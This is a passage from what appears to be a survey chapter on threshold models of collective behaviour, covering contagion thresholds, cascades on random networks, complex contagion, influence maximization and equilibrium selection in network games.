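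For players who want to differ from their neighbours, all three tasks are NP-hard. Deligkas and colleagues suggest that people may coordinate more easily when they want to match, and question whether an outcome that is hard to compute is a plausible prediction. They leave it to experiments to test whether this holds in real groups. NP-hardness describes the most difficult networks, so the best equilibrium of a particular small or regular network may still be obvious.

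How hard it is to find the best equilibrium also depends on payoff differences that thresholds don't capture. In Pęski's game, the greatest equilibrium is best for everyone, and repeated deletion finds it quickly. In the game of Deligkas and colleagues, finding the best equilibrium can be NP-hard even with the same network and thresholds, because players also benefit when they match others in staying out.

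## How a small start spreads through a network

A computer can easily simulate play from one start on one network, but the result holds only for that case. Morris asks which features of a network let a few participants bring in everyone else. He assumes an infinite population in which each player has a limited number of neighbours and a chain of links connects any two players. Everyone has the same fractional threshold q. A finite group joins for reasons outside the game, and from then on all players follow their best responses.

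The contagion threshold is the highest q at which some finite group can spread its action to the whole population. Because the group can be any finite size, the threshold depends on the network and not on the size of the initial group. Morris shows that the threshold is the same whether players move together or one at a time, and whether or not they can abandon the action after adopting it.

### The line and the grid

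On a line, each person has two neighbours. Let q be the share of a person's neighbours who must participate before that person does. If q is at most 1/2, one participating neighbour is enough, so two adjacent people can start and participation spreads outwards in both directions along the whole line. If q is above 1/2, everyone needs both neighbours to participate. The person just beyond either end of a starting group has only one participating neighbour, so participation cannot spread past the group's ends. The contagion threshold of the line is therefore 1/2.

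On a square grid, each person has four neighbours. If q is at most 1/4, one neighbour taking the action is enough for a person to join, so the action spreads. If q is above 1/4, a person needs at least two. Anyone outside a rectangle drawn around the people who start has at most one neighbour inside it, so nobody outside ever joins, however large the rectangle is. The contagion threshold is therefore 1/4, and on a grid with m dimensions it is 1/(2m).

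How easily an action spreads depends on how people's neighbours are arranged as well as how many they have. If people on the square grid also watch their four diagonal neighbours, a person beside a flat edge of the participating group sees three participants out of eight, and the contagion threshold rises to 3/8. If everyone watches the 24 nearest people, the threshold is 5/12, and with the 48 nearest it is 7/16. It approaches 1/2 as the neighbourhoods grow.

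The contagion threshold cannot exceed 1/2 on any network. Morris proved this by counting the links between participants and non-participants. If q, the share of neighbours who must participate before a person joins, is above 1/2, everyone who joins has more links to participants than to non-participants. When they join, their links to participants leave the count and their links to non-participants enter it, so the count falls by at least one. A finite group with 40 links to non-participants can therefore recruit at most 40 people.

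### What stops the spread

Cohesive groups can stop the spread even when q is below 1/2. If every member of a group has more than a share 1 − q of their neighbours inside it, each has less than the required share q outside. If nobody in the group joins at the start, nobody in it can be the first to join later, so the whole group stays out. On an infinite grid where each person has four neighbours, everyone on one side of a horizontal or vertical line forms such a group when q is above 1/4, because each has at least three neighbours on the same side. Such a line can be drawn beside any finite starting group, so a finite start cannot spread to the whole grid.

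Morris proves that cohesive groups are the only obstacle to spread. If q is above the contagion threshold, every finite starting group leaves outside it an infinite group cohesive enough to hold out. In his line of regions with nine people each, the contagion threshold is only 1/10, because when a whole region joins, each person in the next region has only one participant among ten neighbours.

Morris also gives two conditions under which the contagion threshold is close to 1/2. The first is low neighbour growth, meaning the number of people within n steps of a group grows more slowly than exponentially in n. This tends to happen when people's friends know one another. The second is that, far from the start, everyone has roughly the same share of their neighbours on the side the action comes from.

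These conditions are enough because they prevent α from being much below 1/2. If α were 1/3, for example, each layer of people would have twice as many links leading outward as leading back, so the number of links between layers would double at every step. Each person has a limited number of neighbours, so the number of people would also have to grow exponentially, which low neighbour growth rules out. An action whose threshold is slightly lower than α can spread. Morris's intuition is that an action that spreads fast soon reaches people who have too little contact with one another to provide the support that the next people need.

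Both conditions matter. A hierarchy where everyone has nine subordinates and one superior meets the second condition, because each person below the top has the same share of neighbours above them. It fails the first because the population grows ninefold with each level, and its contagion threshold is 1/10. The grid has low neighbour growth but fails the second condition. The people within n steps of a point form a diamond, and someone at a corner has one of their four neighbours closer to the centre, while someone along a side has two.

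A network can have a high contagion threshold without low neighbour growth. Suppose people on a line each know the 100 nearest people on either side, and also belong to a hierarchy in which each has ten subordinates. The number of people within reach grows about tenfold with each step, but the contagion threshold is at least 100/211, or 47 percent. Morris thinks this structure may be closer to real acquaintance networks. The psychologist Stanley Milgram found in 1967 that the median distance between two randomly chosen Americans was five steps. If 200 million people stood in a circle and each knew only the nearest 250 people on either side, the median distance would be 200,000 steps.

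Morris's assumption of a finite starting group also makes it harder for participation to spread. If each person on the infinite square grid instead starts with some small probability, participants are scattered everywhere. When everyone needs two participating neighbours to join, a rectangle of participants can now grow. One extra participant beside an edge gives the next person along that edge a second participating neighbour, so that person joins, and so on until the whole edge has moved outward. Morris cites a result by In Ho Lee and Ákos Valentinyi which suggests that the contagion threshold of the grid would rise from 1/4 to 1/2. In the line of regions it would stay at 1/10, because some pairs of neighbouring regions contain no participants at the start and each pair is cohesive enough to keep participation from spreading into it.

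### Vulnerable players on random networks

The sociologist Duncan Watts wanted to explain why large cascades are rare, and why the event that triggers one often looks just like earlier events that did not. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) links people at random and gives them different thresholds and numbers of neighbours. One person joins at the start, the others respond in random order, and nobody leaves.

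Large random networks with few links per person have hardly any short loops. A neighbour of the first participant therefore has no other participating neighbour to begin with. If that neighbour has k neighbours in all, they join only if their threshold is at most 1/k. Watts calls such people vulnerable and everyone else stable. He argues that a cascade can reach a substantial share of a very large network, which he calls a global cascade, only if the vulnerable people form a connected cluster that itself makes up a substantial share of the network. This happens when

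Σ k(k − 1) F(1/k) p_k > z.

Here p_k is the share of people with k neighbours, z is the average number of neighbours, and F(1/k) is the share of people with thresholds at or below 1/k. The sum runs over all values of k.

The condition follows from tracing the action along one link. A person with k neighbours can be reached through k links, so the link leads to such a person with probability k p_k/z. That person is vulnerable with probability F(1/k) and can pass the action on through k − 1 other links. Multiplying these three quantities and adding over all k gives the average number of new links the action travels along for each link it has already used. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal (2026), in *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades*, call this number κ. It equals Watts's sum divided by z, so his condition is that κ is above 1.

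Watts's main example gives everyone a threshold of 0.18, so people with up to five neighbours are vulnerable. Suppose any two people are linked with the same small probability, and people have four neighbours on average.

| Neighbours | Share of people | Vulnerable? | k(k − 1) × share, if vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 9.2% | Yes, if they have a neighbour | 0 |
| 2 | 14.7% | Yes | 0.29 |
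| 3 | 19.5% | Yes | 1.17 |
| 4 | 19.5% | Yes | 2.34 |
| 5 | 15.6% | Yes | 3.13 |
| 6 or more | 21.5% | No | 0 |

The sum is 6.94, which is more than 4, so global cascades are possible and κ is 1.73. κ is 0.98 for an average of one neighbour, 1.94 for three, 1.33 for five and 0.91 for six. Global cascades are therefore possible only if the average is between about 1.02 and 5.76.

Cascades fail outside this range for opposite reasons. With an average of one neighbour, nearly everyone is vulnerable, but the network consists of small separate pieces. With an average of six, about 45 percent of people are vulnerable, but they have the fewest links, so a random link leads to one of them only 29 percent of the time.

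In simulations with 10,000 people, Watts found that successful cascades reached almost everyone in the largest connected part of the network, including the stable people. Once the vulnerable cluster has joined, many stable people have several participating neighbours. The chance of a successful cascade was close to the share of people who belonged to the vulnerable cluster or had a neighbour in it.

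Near the lower end of the range, cascades come in all sizes. Near the upper end, almost every start dies out at once, but a very rare one reaches nearly everybody. In one set of 1,000 trials, with 1,000 people and an average of 6.14 neighbours, only one start spread that far, and someone who saw only the other 999 trials would have judged the network safe.

Watts's condition is exact only for infinite networks. Simulations in *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) produced global cascades well outside the predicted range. In a finite network, two vulnerable people who have joined may share a stable neighbour. If that neighbour joins too, the cascade can spread to another vulnerable cluster.

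### When thresholds vary

Morris's limit of 1/2 applies only when everybody has the same threshold. Suppose each person on a line has one extra friend who knows nobody else. The people on the line have a threshold of 1/3, and the extra friends have a threshold of 1. The average threshold is 2/3, but an action still spreads from two adjacent people on the line to everyone. Each person on the line joins once one of their three neighbours has, and each extra friend joins once their only neighbour has.

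Variation in thresholds can also stop a cascade that would spread if everyone had the same threshold. On a line where each person has two neighbours and a threshold of 0.4, one acting neighbour is enough, so an action spreads without limit. If a random 1 percent of people instead have a threshold of 0.6, they need both neighbours to act, and the action stops at the first such person in each direction. On average it reaches 99 people on each side. Morris's cohesion argument still works when thresholds vary. An action cannot spread into a group if each member i has more than a share 1 − q_i of their neighbours inside the group, where q_i is that member's threshold.

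A cascade can usually get around a reluctant person in a random network, but not on a line, so variation in thresholds tends to help cascades in Watts's model. With an average of six neighbours and a common threshold of 0.18, κ is 0.91. If half the people have a threshold of 0.10 and the other half 0.26, the average is still 0.18, but κ rises to 2.59. The first half are now vulnerable with up to ten neighbours, which outweighs the second half being vulnerable only with three or fewer. Watts found the same with normally distributed thresholds, where a larger standard deviation widened the range of networks in which global cascades were possible.

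Variation in the number of neighbours had the opposite effect when he held the average number and the thresholds fixed. People who are vulnerable because they have few neighbours can pass the action on to only a few others, whereas people who are vulnerable because of low thresholds can have many links.

### When more links help

In Watts's example, adding links eventually stops cascades. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal show that whether this happens depends on how many people have thresholds close to zero. They use Beta distributions for the thresholds, as Fontanari did for crowds, and a smaller α again means more people with very low thresholds.

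Among people with many neighbours (large k), the share who are vulnerable falls as k^(−α), while the number of others each can influence grows in proportion to k. In large random networks where every pair of people is equally likely to be linked, κ is therefore proportional to z^(1 − α) once the average number of neighbours, z, is high. Quadrupling z then doubles κ if α is 1/2 and cuts it to a quarter if α is 2. The effect of adding links reverses at α = 1, which is also where Fontanari found the transition in a crowd where everyone watches everyone else.

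At α = 1 the two effects balance, and κ approaches a fixed value as the network becomes denser. For example, if thresholds are spread evenly between zero and twice their average, κ approaches 1 divided by twice the average. An average threshold of 0.25 gives a limit of 2, so global cascades remain possible however dense the network becomes. If the average is 0.7, the limit is 0.71, which is too low for global cascades in a very dense network.

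Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal then let the number of neighbours vary widely too, using a family of distributions with a parameter α_d, which is small when many people have few neighbours. If α is between 1 and α_d + 2, κ still falls in proportion to z^(1 − α), because well-connected people are seldom vulnerable. If α is above α_d + 2, well-connected people are so rarely vulnerable that κ depends on the people with few neighbours, who become scarcer as links are added. κ then falls in proportion to z^(−(α_d + 1)), whatever α is, so with α_d = 0.75, doubling the average number of neighbours cuts κ to about 30 percent of its value.

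These results assume that thresholds are independent of the number of neighbours and that the network has few short loops. A κ above 1 means that a tiny start can grow into a global cascade, but it doesn't give the cascade's probability or final size.

### The worst possible start

Watts's condition concerns a random start in a very large random network. The manager of a particular organisation may want to know whether any small group could set off a cascade there. Harris and Topaz (2026) study this question in *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*, for institutions such as police departments and banks, where some members may start behaving harmfully and others may follow. In their model, members who start behaving harmfully never stop.

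Each person i has a positive absolute threshold θ_i, the pressure from colleagues needed to make i join, in addition to the pressure from the institution's rules and incentives. As in the general threshold game, each colleague who joins adds their own weight to the pressure on i. Harris and Topaz prove that no group of k or fewer people can recruit anyone else exactly when, for every person i, the k largest weights on i add up to less than θ_i.

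Suppose someone has a threshold of 1 and feels a pressure of 0.3 from each of five colleagues who takes part. Three participants produce a total pressure of 0.9, so it takes four to recruit this person. If one of the five is a manager who exerts a pressure of 0.9, the manager and one other colleague are enough.

The proof only has to consider the first step. If the k largest weights on each person add up to less than that person's threshold, no group of k people can recruit anyone in the first step. Since nothing has changed, nobody joins later either. Conversely, if the k largest weights on someone add up to at least their threshold, the k people with those weights will recruit that person.

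The condition is easy to check. Harris and Topaz show that finding the cheapest way to make a failing institution meet it, by reducing baseline pressure or peer influence, is a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve efficiently. But under the theorem a single recruit counts as a cascade, so an institution that fails the test might lose one more person or all of them.

### Why behaviour spreads differently from disease

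According to *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), an epidemic can spread through a network where people have similar numbers of neighbours, z on average, if its transmission rate is above 1/z, whereas a global cascade is possible if the threshold everyone shares is below 1/z. Adding links raises z, which makes the condition for an epidemic easier to meet and the condition for a cascade harder.

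The position of links matters as well as their number. In 1973, Granovetter argued that things spread to more people through weak ties, because acquaintances connect distant parts of a society while close friends mostly know the same people. The sociologists Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, argue that this holds for what they call simple contagions, where contact with one source is enough, but not for complex contagions, which require contact with at least two.

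The distinction between simple and complex contagion depends on the number of sources, not the number of exposures. If each meeting with an infected person transmits a disease with probability 10 percent, ten meetings with the same person give a 65 percent chance of infection. But hearing an unlikely story ten times from the same person may be no more convincing than hearing it once, while hearing it from two people may be more convincing. Besides credibility, Centola and Macy list three reasons for needing several sources. An action may be worthwhile only if others take part, as in a threshold game. It may seem legitimate only once several friends do it. And excitement can build up in a gathering.

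They illustrate the effect of long links with a ring in which each person knows the two nearest people on either side. If everyone joins once two people they know have joined, the action spreads steadily round the ring, because the next person always knows the last two who joined. A disease would need only one link to reach the far side. The action needs three links: two to one person, and a third to that person's neighbour, who also sees the first person join. If everyone needs *a* participants, it takes *a*(*a* + 1)/2 links.

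Rewiring, which moves existing links to random places, can also hinder an action's spread by removing links it was spreading through. On a ring where each person has four neighbours, three links join one neighbourhood to the next, and all three are needed. With ten neighbours each, there are 15 such links, of which 12 are spare, so some rewiring can be harmless.

Centola and Macy then simulated 40,000 people on a grid with eight neighbours each and randomly rewired a growing share of the links. When one participating neighbour was enough to make a person join, rewiring always made the action spread faster. When two were needed, a little rewiring had no effect, a moderate amount made it faster, and the action failed to spread once more than about 10 percent of links were random. When three were needed, the limit was about 3 percent. Every run ended with either at least 99 percent of people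 joining or fewer than 1 percent. The results were similar with normally distributed thresholds. When some people had far more neighbours than others, almost all actions that needed more than one participating neighbour failed to spread once 0.1 percent of links were random.

### Long links and occasional early joiners

Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, show that a small change to the model reverses this conclusion. They take a ring in which each person has four neighbours and replace the links between people two places apart with random links. If everyone needs two participating neighbours before joining, the action stops, because the next person round the ring has only one. The change is to let a person with only one participating neighbour join with a small probability in each round, so the action can continue.

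The action now spreads slowly around the ring through these early joiners. Once the stretch of participants has grown to somewhat more than √n people, in a population of n, some distant person is likely to have two random links into it. That person joins and starts a new stretch elsewhere. The total time grows roughly in proportion to √n, compared with n on the original ring, so a population 100 times larger takes about ten times as long instead of 100 times. The probability of joining early only has to be well above 1/√n, which is one in a thousand for a million people.

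Joining must also be fairly lasting. Centola and Macy had tried random decisions too and still found that rewiring hindered the spread, but people in their model decided again in each round, so most early joiners soon dropped out. Eckles and colleagues think many of these decisions have some inertia. They also simulated changes to hundreds of real social networks and found that random links shortened the time to spread more than links between friends of friends did.

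The evidence since 2007 supports parts of both arguments. *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) reviews controlled experiments in which behaviour spread better on clustered networks, where people's neighbours tend to know one another. It also reviews observational work in which models with reinforcement explained adoption better than models without it. But Eckles and colleagues point out that people often adopt with just one adopting neighbour, even in studies that report complex contagion. In the data they examined, a second adopting neighbour raised the adoption rate less than fivefold, whereas under a strict threshold of two, nobody with only one adopting neighbour would adopt. Reinforcement therefore does affect adoption, but the rigid thresholds that make long links useless seem to describe most people poorly. In a small network or a short experiment, the slow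 early phase may still last long enough for behaviour to spread better on a clustered network.

Other work suggests that the length of a link is not the main obstacle to spread. According to the review chapter *Complex contagions* (2022), wide bridges between groups can span great distances, as when many users of a social media site share the same faraway friends. On random networks with Watts's kind of threshold, according to *Percolation on complex networks* (2021), clustering makes cascades smaller when people have very few or very many neighbours and larger in between. In the simulations of *Fragmented social networks promote complex behavioural contagions over infectious disease spread*, a behaviour that individuals copied from the majority crossed between groups more efficiently in divided networks, which slowed the spread of a disease.

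The same kind of behaviour may spread differently in different societies. In *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies*, Lorenzetti, Szekely and colleagues (2026) simulated a coordination game in which a new norm competes with an established one, and people sometimes imitate those around them and otherwise respond to payoffs. They did not fix in advance how many sources a person needs before adopting the norm. When the new norm was easy to follow and people seldom imitated, it spread like a simple contagion. When it was burdensome and people were strongly conformist, it grew slowly at first and depended on the first adopters being clustered. If they had too few links to one another, even an advantageous norm could fail.

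### Choosing who starts

In Watts's model, a well-connected starter is more likely to set off a global cascade. If the vulnerable cluster contains a share S of the population, a starter with k neighbours does so with probability 1 − (1 − S)^k. When S is 1 percent, this is about 4 percent for a starter with four neighbours and 18 percent for one with 20. But if everybody needs two participating neighbours before joining, a single starter recruits nobody, however many neighbours the starter has.

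The computer scientists David Kempe, Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos treated the choice of starters as an optimisation problem in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2003). An organiser can recruit k people and wants as many others as possible to follow. Each person gives their neighbours weights that add up to at most 1, and joins when the total weight of the participating neighbours reaches their own threshold, a random number between 0 and 1. The organiser knows the weights but not the thresholds, and so chooses the k starters that maximise the expected number of participants.

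Finding the best k starters is NP-hard, but random thresholds create diminishing returns, so an extra starter adds no more people to a large group than to a smaller group within it. The proof replaces the thresholds with an equivalent random choice. Each person picks at most one neighbour in advance, choosing each with a probability equal to that neighbour's weight, and joins if following the picks from person to person leads to a starter. The probabilities are the same because a random threshold is as likely to fall below the total weight of the participants as the pick is to land on one of them. Once the picks are fixed, a new starter adds only the people whose chains lead to that starter and to nobody already chosen, and enlarging the group never increases the number of such people.

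Diminishing returns justify a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the person who most increases the expected total. At each step, adding some member of the best possible group of k people would close at least 1/k of the remaining gap between the greedy group's total and the best group's, so the greedy choice does too. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of its original size, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37 percent. The greedy group therefore achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible total. In practice the organiser estimates the totals by simulation, which lowers the guarantee slightly.

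If thresholds are fixed and known, the guarantee can disappear. Suppose 100 people each know only Ann and Ben and will join only after both have joined. Dan has three followers who will join if he does, and Eve has three who will join if she does. The organiser can recruit two people. The greedy method chooses Dan, for a total of four participants, and then Eve, for a total of eight, because Ann would have added only herself at either step. Recruiting Ann and Ben would have produced 102 participants. With random thresholds, and equal weights on Ann and Ben, Ann alone would attract 50 of the 100 on average, so the greedy method would choose her first and then Ben. *Influence Maximization for Fixed Heterogeneous Thresholds* describes finding the best starters as computationally hard and notes that researchers have proposed many heuristics for it.

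In *On Influence, Stable Behavior, and the Most Influential Individuals in Networks* (2014), the computer scientists Mohammad Irfan and Luis Ortiz study the equilibria of a game in which influence can be positive or negative, without modelling how behaviour spreads. They choose a desired equilibrium, then look for a small group of players who can rule out every other equilibrium by acting as they do in the desired one.

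Neary's six-player example has four equilibria. Knowing that players 1 and 4 both join is enough to identify the one where everybody joins, since no other equilibrium includes both. For the one where nobody joins, it is enough to know that player 2 does not, because player 2 joins in the other three.

Even if a group's actions are consistent with only one equilibrium, they may not start a cascade that reaches it. If players 1 and 4 join and stay in, player 5 follows, but the process stops there because player 2 sees only one participant and needs two. This outcome is not an equilibrium of the game, since players 1 and 4 would both rather leave. Irfan and Ortiz's criterion assumes that everybody, including the chosen players, ends up content with their own action, and does not explain how the players get there. Applying it also requires knowing the equilibria, and a large network can have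 far too many to list.

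## Which equilibrium is reached

Granovetter's process always stops at the least equilibrium, but most of the games described so far have others. Predicting one of them requires a further assumption about the players, such as how far ahead they look, whether they can make agreements, or how often they make mistakes. Game theorists call this equilibrium selection, and the assumptions they have tried lead to different predictions for the same crowd.

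### Short-sighted and far-sighted players

Granovetter's rioters need to know only their own thresholds and how many people are rioting now. They do not plan together or consider who will follow them. The least equilibrium is therefore the worst coordination failure possible among people who all act on their own preferences.

There is a reason to favour the greatest equilibrium if the game has positive spillovers, meaning that a player's payoff rises when others join, whatever that player does. The greatest equilibrium is then *Pareto-dominant*, so everyone does at least as well in it as in any other equilibrium. Players who make the same choice in both equilibria benefit because more others join in the greatest one. Players who join only in the greatest equilibrium would do at least as well there as in the smaller one even if they stayed out, and joining is at least as good for them as staying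 out.

In the gapped crowd, with thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 99, nobody is worse off in the full riot than in the riot of one. Suppose a rioter gets m − t, where m is the number of other rioters and t is the rioter's own threshold, and everyone else gets 0. In the riot of one, everybody gets 0. In the riot of 100, the instigator gets 99, the two people with threshold 2 get 97 each, and the person with threshold 99 gets 0. This comparison leaves out the owners of the broken windows, who are not players.

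With positive spillovers the greatest equilibrium is also *coalition-proof*, meaning that no group of players can agree on a change that benefits all of them and that no member or subgroup would then want to break. The riot of one is not coalition-proof, because the two people with threshold 2 can agree to join the riot together. Each then sees two other rioters and has no reason to leave, and everybody else follows.

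A group can sometimes do better than it does in a coalition-proof equilibrium. In Schelling's example, 31 people would each get 1.5 if they all joined, but each of them prefers to stay out whatever the others do, so nobody joins in the only equilibrium. That equilibrium is coalition-proof because anyone who agreed to join would gain by breaking the agreement.

Players who cannot make agreements may still reach the greatest equilibrium by looking ahead. Suppose they move one at a time, each moves once and sees the earlier moves, and each works out how later players will respond. Langtry and colleagues prove that when preferences are linear-quadratic, the greatest equilibrium is the only outcome of such play, in whatever order the players move. (The term for this kind of solution is *subgame perfect equilibrium*: every player's plan is a best response at every point the game could reach.)

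The linear-quadratic payoff derived earlier gives 0 to anyone who stays out, and the proof depends on this. The proof works backwards from the last player, who plays a best response. For an earlier player, Ann, we assume that the players after her will always settle on the largest group that can support itself, given the choices already made.

1. If Ann belongs to the largest such group among those still to move, her joining brings that group about. She then gets at least 0, so she joins, with ties going to joining.
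2. If she does not belong to it, joining must cost her something. Otherwise she and the people who followed her would all be content to take part, and they would form a self-supporting group that includes her.

In the gapped crowd, this reasoning leads to a riot of 100. Suppose people move in order of their thresholds. After the instigator breaks a window, the first person with threshold 2 sees only one rioter. But if this person joins, the other person with threshold 2 will see two rioters and join, then the person with threshold 3 will see three, and so on. The first person with threshold 2 therefore gets a payoff of 97 by joining and 0 by staying out. In this order, only one person has to look ahead, and only one other person has to respond for the crowd to get past the gap. If the person with threshold 99 has to move first, that person must trust that all 99 others will join in turn.

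Positive spillovers alone would not be enough for the result. Ann and Ben, for example, are neighbours with untidy front yards. Tidying lowers Ann's payoff by 1, and a tidy yard next door raises it by 2, whether or not she tidies her own. Ben wants to tidy exactly when Ann does. If they choose simultaneously, Ann never tidies, so neither does Ben, and this is the only equilibrium. If Ann moves first, she tidies because Ben will follow, and her payoff is 2 − 1 = 1. Far-sighted play has then gone beyond the greatest equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Both tidying is not an equilibrium of that game, because Ann would rather stop once Ben has tidied. With linear-quadratic preferences this cannot happen, because Ann would gain nothing from Ben's yard while hers was untidy.

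This weakens Granovetter's complaint about how games handle different people deciding in turn. The complaint was fair to Brown's and Berk's models, but a sequential game can include a hundred different people acting in any order, and it predicts 100 rioters where his process stops at one. His process stops because people respond only to the current number of rioters. The order in which they act would not stop it by itself. However, the game requires everyone to know everyone else's threshold and be sure that the others will reason as they do, which is a lot to assume of a crowd in a square.

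### Leading in order to be followed

Xue (2006), in *Collective Behavior with Endogenous Thresholds*, similarly criticises Granovetter's model because its players respond to how many others have already moved and ignore their own influence on the others' choices. He relaxes the strong assumption that players know one another's preferences and lets them choose when to move.

His example is a hunger strike in which "joining" means leaving the square. A student who leaves bears a private cost in shame and can never return. Each student gets a benefit of 1 if every student leaves, and nothing otherwise. Most students have a cost below 1, but a few have a cost above 1 and will never leave.

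Suppose two students' costs are each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.01, so that about 1 percent of students are extremists. If they must announce their choices at the same moment, neither leaves. If each leaves when their cost is at most c, a student whose cost is exactly c must expect to gain as much as they lose by leaving. So c must equal the chance that the other student leaves, which is c/1.01, and this is true only if c is 0.

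If the students can choose over two periods, each can risk leaving first, because the other will see it and follow unless that student is an extremist. In the equilibrium Xue constructs, a student leaves at once if their cost is at most about 0.905, and otherwise waits to see what the other does. The probability that both leave is about 97 percent. Xue proves more generally that as extremists become rare and players become patient, the probability that everybody leaves approaches 1.

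In this model the thresholds result from the players' reasoning. In a group of 100, a student with a given cost might leave once at least 20 others have, because the chance that all the rest will follow is then high enough to justify leaving.

Taking turns helps here only because the action that needs followers is irreversible. In Xue's second example, two countries decide whether to build weapons, and each has some small chance of wanting to build regardless of what the other does. Building is irreversible, but a country that holds back today can still build tomorrow, so under his conditions there is no chance that both refrain, even if they can choose when to move. Xue connects the hunger strike to the students in Tiananmen Square in 1989, whose leaders asked them to announce simultaneously whether they would stay. He acknowledges that his claim that most of them would have preferred to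 leave is speculation.

### Risk dominance

A player who cannot observe the others or trust them to look ahead may prefer the safer action. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten made this idea precise for two-player games in 1988. As Dall'Asta states their definition, an equilibrium is *risk-dominant* if each player's equilibrium action is a best response whenever the other player takes their own equilibrium action with probability at least one half.

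The usual illustration is the stag hunt. Two hunters who both go after a stag get 4 each, a hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. If the other hunts the stag with probability p, hunting the stag gives an expected 4p, which is at least as good as hunting a hare when p is at least 3/4. Both hunters do better in the equilibrium where they hunt the stag, but the one where they hunt hares is risk-dominant.

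When everybody has the same fractional threshold, joining is risk-dominant if the threshold is below one half, and staying out is risk-dominant if it is above. In Morris's model the contagion threshold is at most one half, so only risk-dominant actions can spread.

In a crowd like Granovetter's, joining is the safer action for people with thresholds below one half, and staying out is safer for the rest. Comparing each person's threshold with one half therefore shows which action that person is inclined to take, but not which equilibrium the crowd will reach.

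### Risk dominance for a distribution of thresholds

Pęski extends the idea to large populations whose thresholds differ. He calls a pattern a *fuzzy convention* x if almost everybody with a threshold below x joins and almost everybody with a threshold above x stays out. Almost everyone then sees a share F(x) of their neighbours joining, so the pattern is an equilibrium only if F(x) = x, which is Granovetter's condition again. Among these candidates, Pęski selects the x that maximises

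∫₀ˣ (y − F⁻¹(y)) dy.

If people are lined up from the lowest threshold to the highest, F⁻¹(y) is the threshold of the person a share y of the way along the line. If they join in that order, this person joins when participation is y, and y − F⁻¹(y) is their gain or loss from joining. The integral adds up these gains and losses as participation rises to x. On Schelling's diagram, it equals the area where F is above the 45-degree line minus the area where F is below it, up to x. The integral is also the potential of a game in which everybody responds to the whole crowd. Pęski credits this formula to a 2006 paper by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin.

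If everyone has the same threshold t, the integral is x²/2 − tx. This is 0 when nobody joins and ½ − t when everybody does, so everybody joins in the selected equilibrium exactly when t is below one half. Pęski's criterion therefore reduces to risk dominance when thresholds are equal. An earlier version of his paper, *Fuzzy Conventions* (2021), shows that the selected outcome converges to the risk-dominant one as the differences between thresholds vanish.

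In Pęski's crowd, described earlier, 30 percent always join and 30 percent never do. Whether the middle 40 percent share a threshold of 0.55 or 0.4, the stable equilibria have 30 and 70 percent joining. With a threshold of 0 for those who always join, the integral up to 0.3 is 0.3²/2 = 0.045. Extending it to 0.7 adds 0.2 for the rising participation and subtracts 0.4 times the middle group's threshold.

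| Threshold of the middle group | Integral at 30% | Integral at 70% | Selected equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.045 | 0.025 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 0.045 | 0.085 | 70% |

The change from 30 to 70 percent is 0.4 × (0.5 − threshold), so the middle group joins if its threshold is below one half, the midpoint between 30 and 70 percent. If 10 percent always joined and 50 percent never did, the equilibria would be 10 and 50 percent and their midpoint 30 percent, so a middle group with a threshold of 0.4 would stay out.

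The three assumptions now give different predictions for the crowds met so far.

| Crowd | Short-sighted, from zero | Far-sighted | Highest potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gapped crowd | 1 rioter | 100 rioters | 1 rioter |
| Pęski's, threshold 0.55 | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Pęski's, threshold 0.4 | 30% | 70% | 70% |

The result for the gapped crowd is close. A full riot has 4,950 pairs of rioters and the thresholds add up to 4,951, so its potential is −1, against 0 for the riot of one. If the person with threshold 99 had a threshold of 97 instead, the full riot would have the higher potential. The potential depends on everybody's threshold, but Granovetter's process would still stop at one rioter because it never reaches that person.

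### The city and the random network

Pęski argues that the potential criterion does more than rank equilibria, because on some networks the equilibria it does not select disappear. He simulated about 60,000 people with about 120 neighbours each, on two networks. In the random network, neighbours came from anywhere in the population. In the "city", people lived on a grid, and each person's neighbours filled a square 11 places wide centred on them. For each draw of thresholds, he computed the least and the greatest equilibrium.

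On the random network, participation was close to 30 percent in the least equilibrium and 70 percent in the greatest, for both thresholds. In the city, participation was about 70 percent in both equilibria when the threshold was 0.4. When the threshold was 0.55, it was about 30 percent in the least equilibrium and, in most draws, in the greatest one too.

The city differs from a random network because neighbourhoods overlap. With a threshold of 0.4, a person in the middle group joins if at least 48 of their 120 neighbours do. On average, 36 of those neighbours are people who always join, but by chance about one person in a hundred has at least 48 such neighbours. On a random network these people are scattered, so their joining hardly affects anybody. In the city, the person next door has almost the same neighbours and so is likely to be close to 48 too, and a patch where the middle group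 joins can form.

Whether the patch grows depends on the people at its edge. About half their neighbours are inside the patch, where 70 percent join, and half are outside, where 30 percent do, so they see about 50 percent joining. That is enough for a threshold of 0.4, and the patch expands. With a threshold of 0.55, people at the edge leave and the patch shrinks, even if it started as the whole city apart from one spot where few people joined.

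A patch can also reach an area with unusually many people who never join. On a line, such an area stops the patch from spreading. Pęski's result therefore requires at least two dimensions, where the patch can spread around the area.

Pęski proves that every sufficiently large network where no single neighbour matters much almost certainly has an equilibrium close to the selected convention, and that on some networks, including city-like ones, every equilibrium is close to it. The selected convention is therefore the only prediction that is robust to mistakes about the network. For the crowd with threshold 0.4, a prediction of 70 percent will almost certainly be near some equilibrium on any of these networks, while a prediction of 30 percent will be far from every equilibrium if the network is city-like.

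However, a prediction can be close to an equilibrium and still not match the outcome players reach. On the random network, short-sighted players who start from zero stop at 30 percent with either threshold, not at the robust prediction of 70 percent. The results also assume that each person's threshold is independent of their neighbours' thresholds. Pęski says this assumption suits only some applications. It fits poorly where like-minded people live near one another. The results do not cover the sparse networks of Watts's model, where a single neighbour can be decisive.

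### Small private uncertainty

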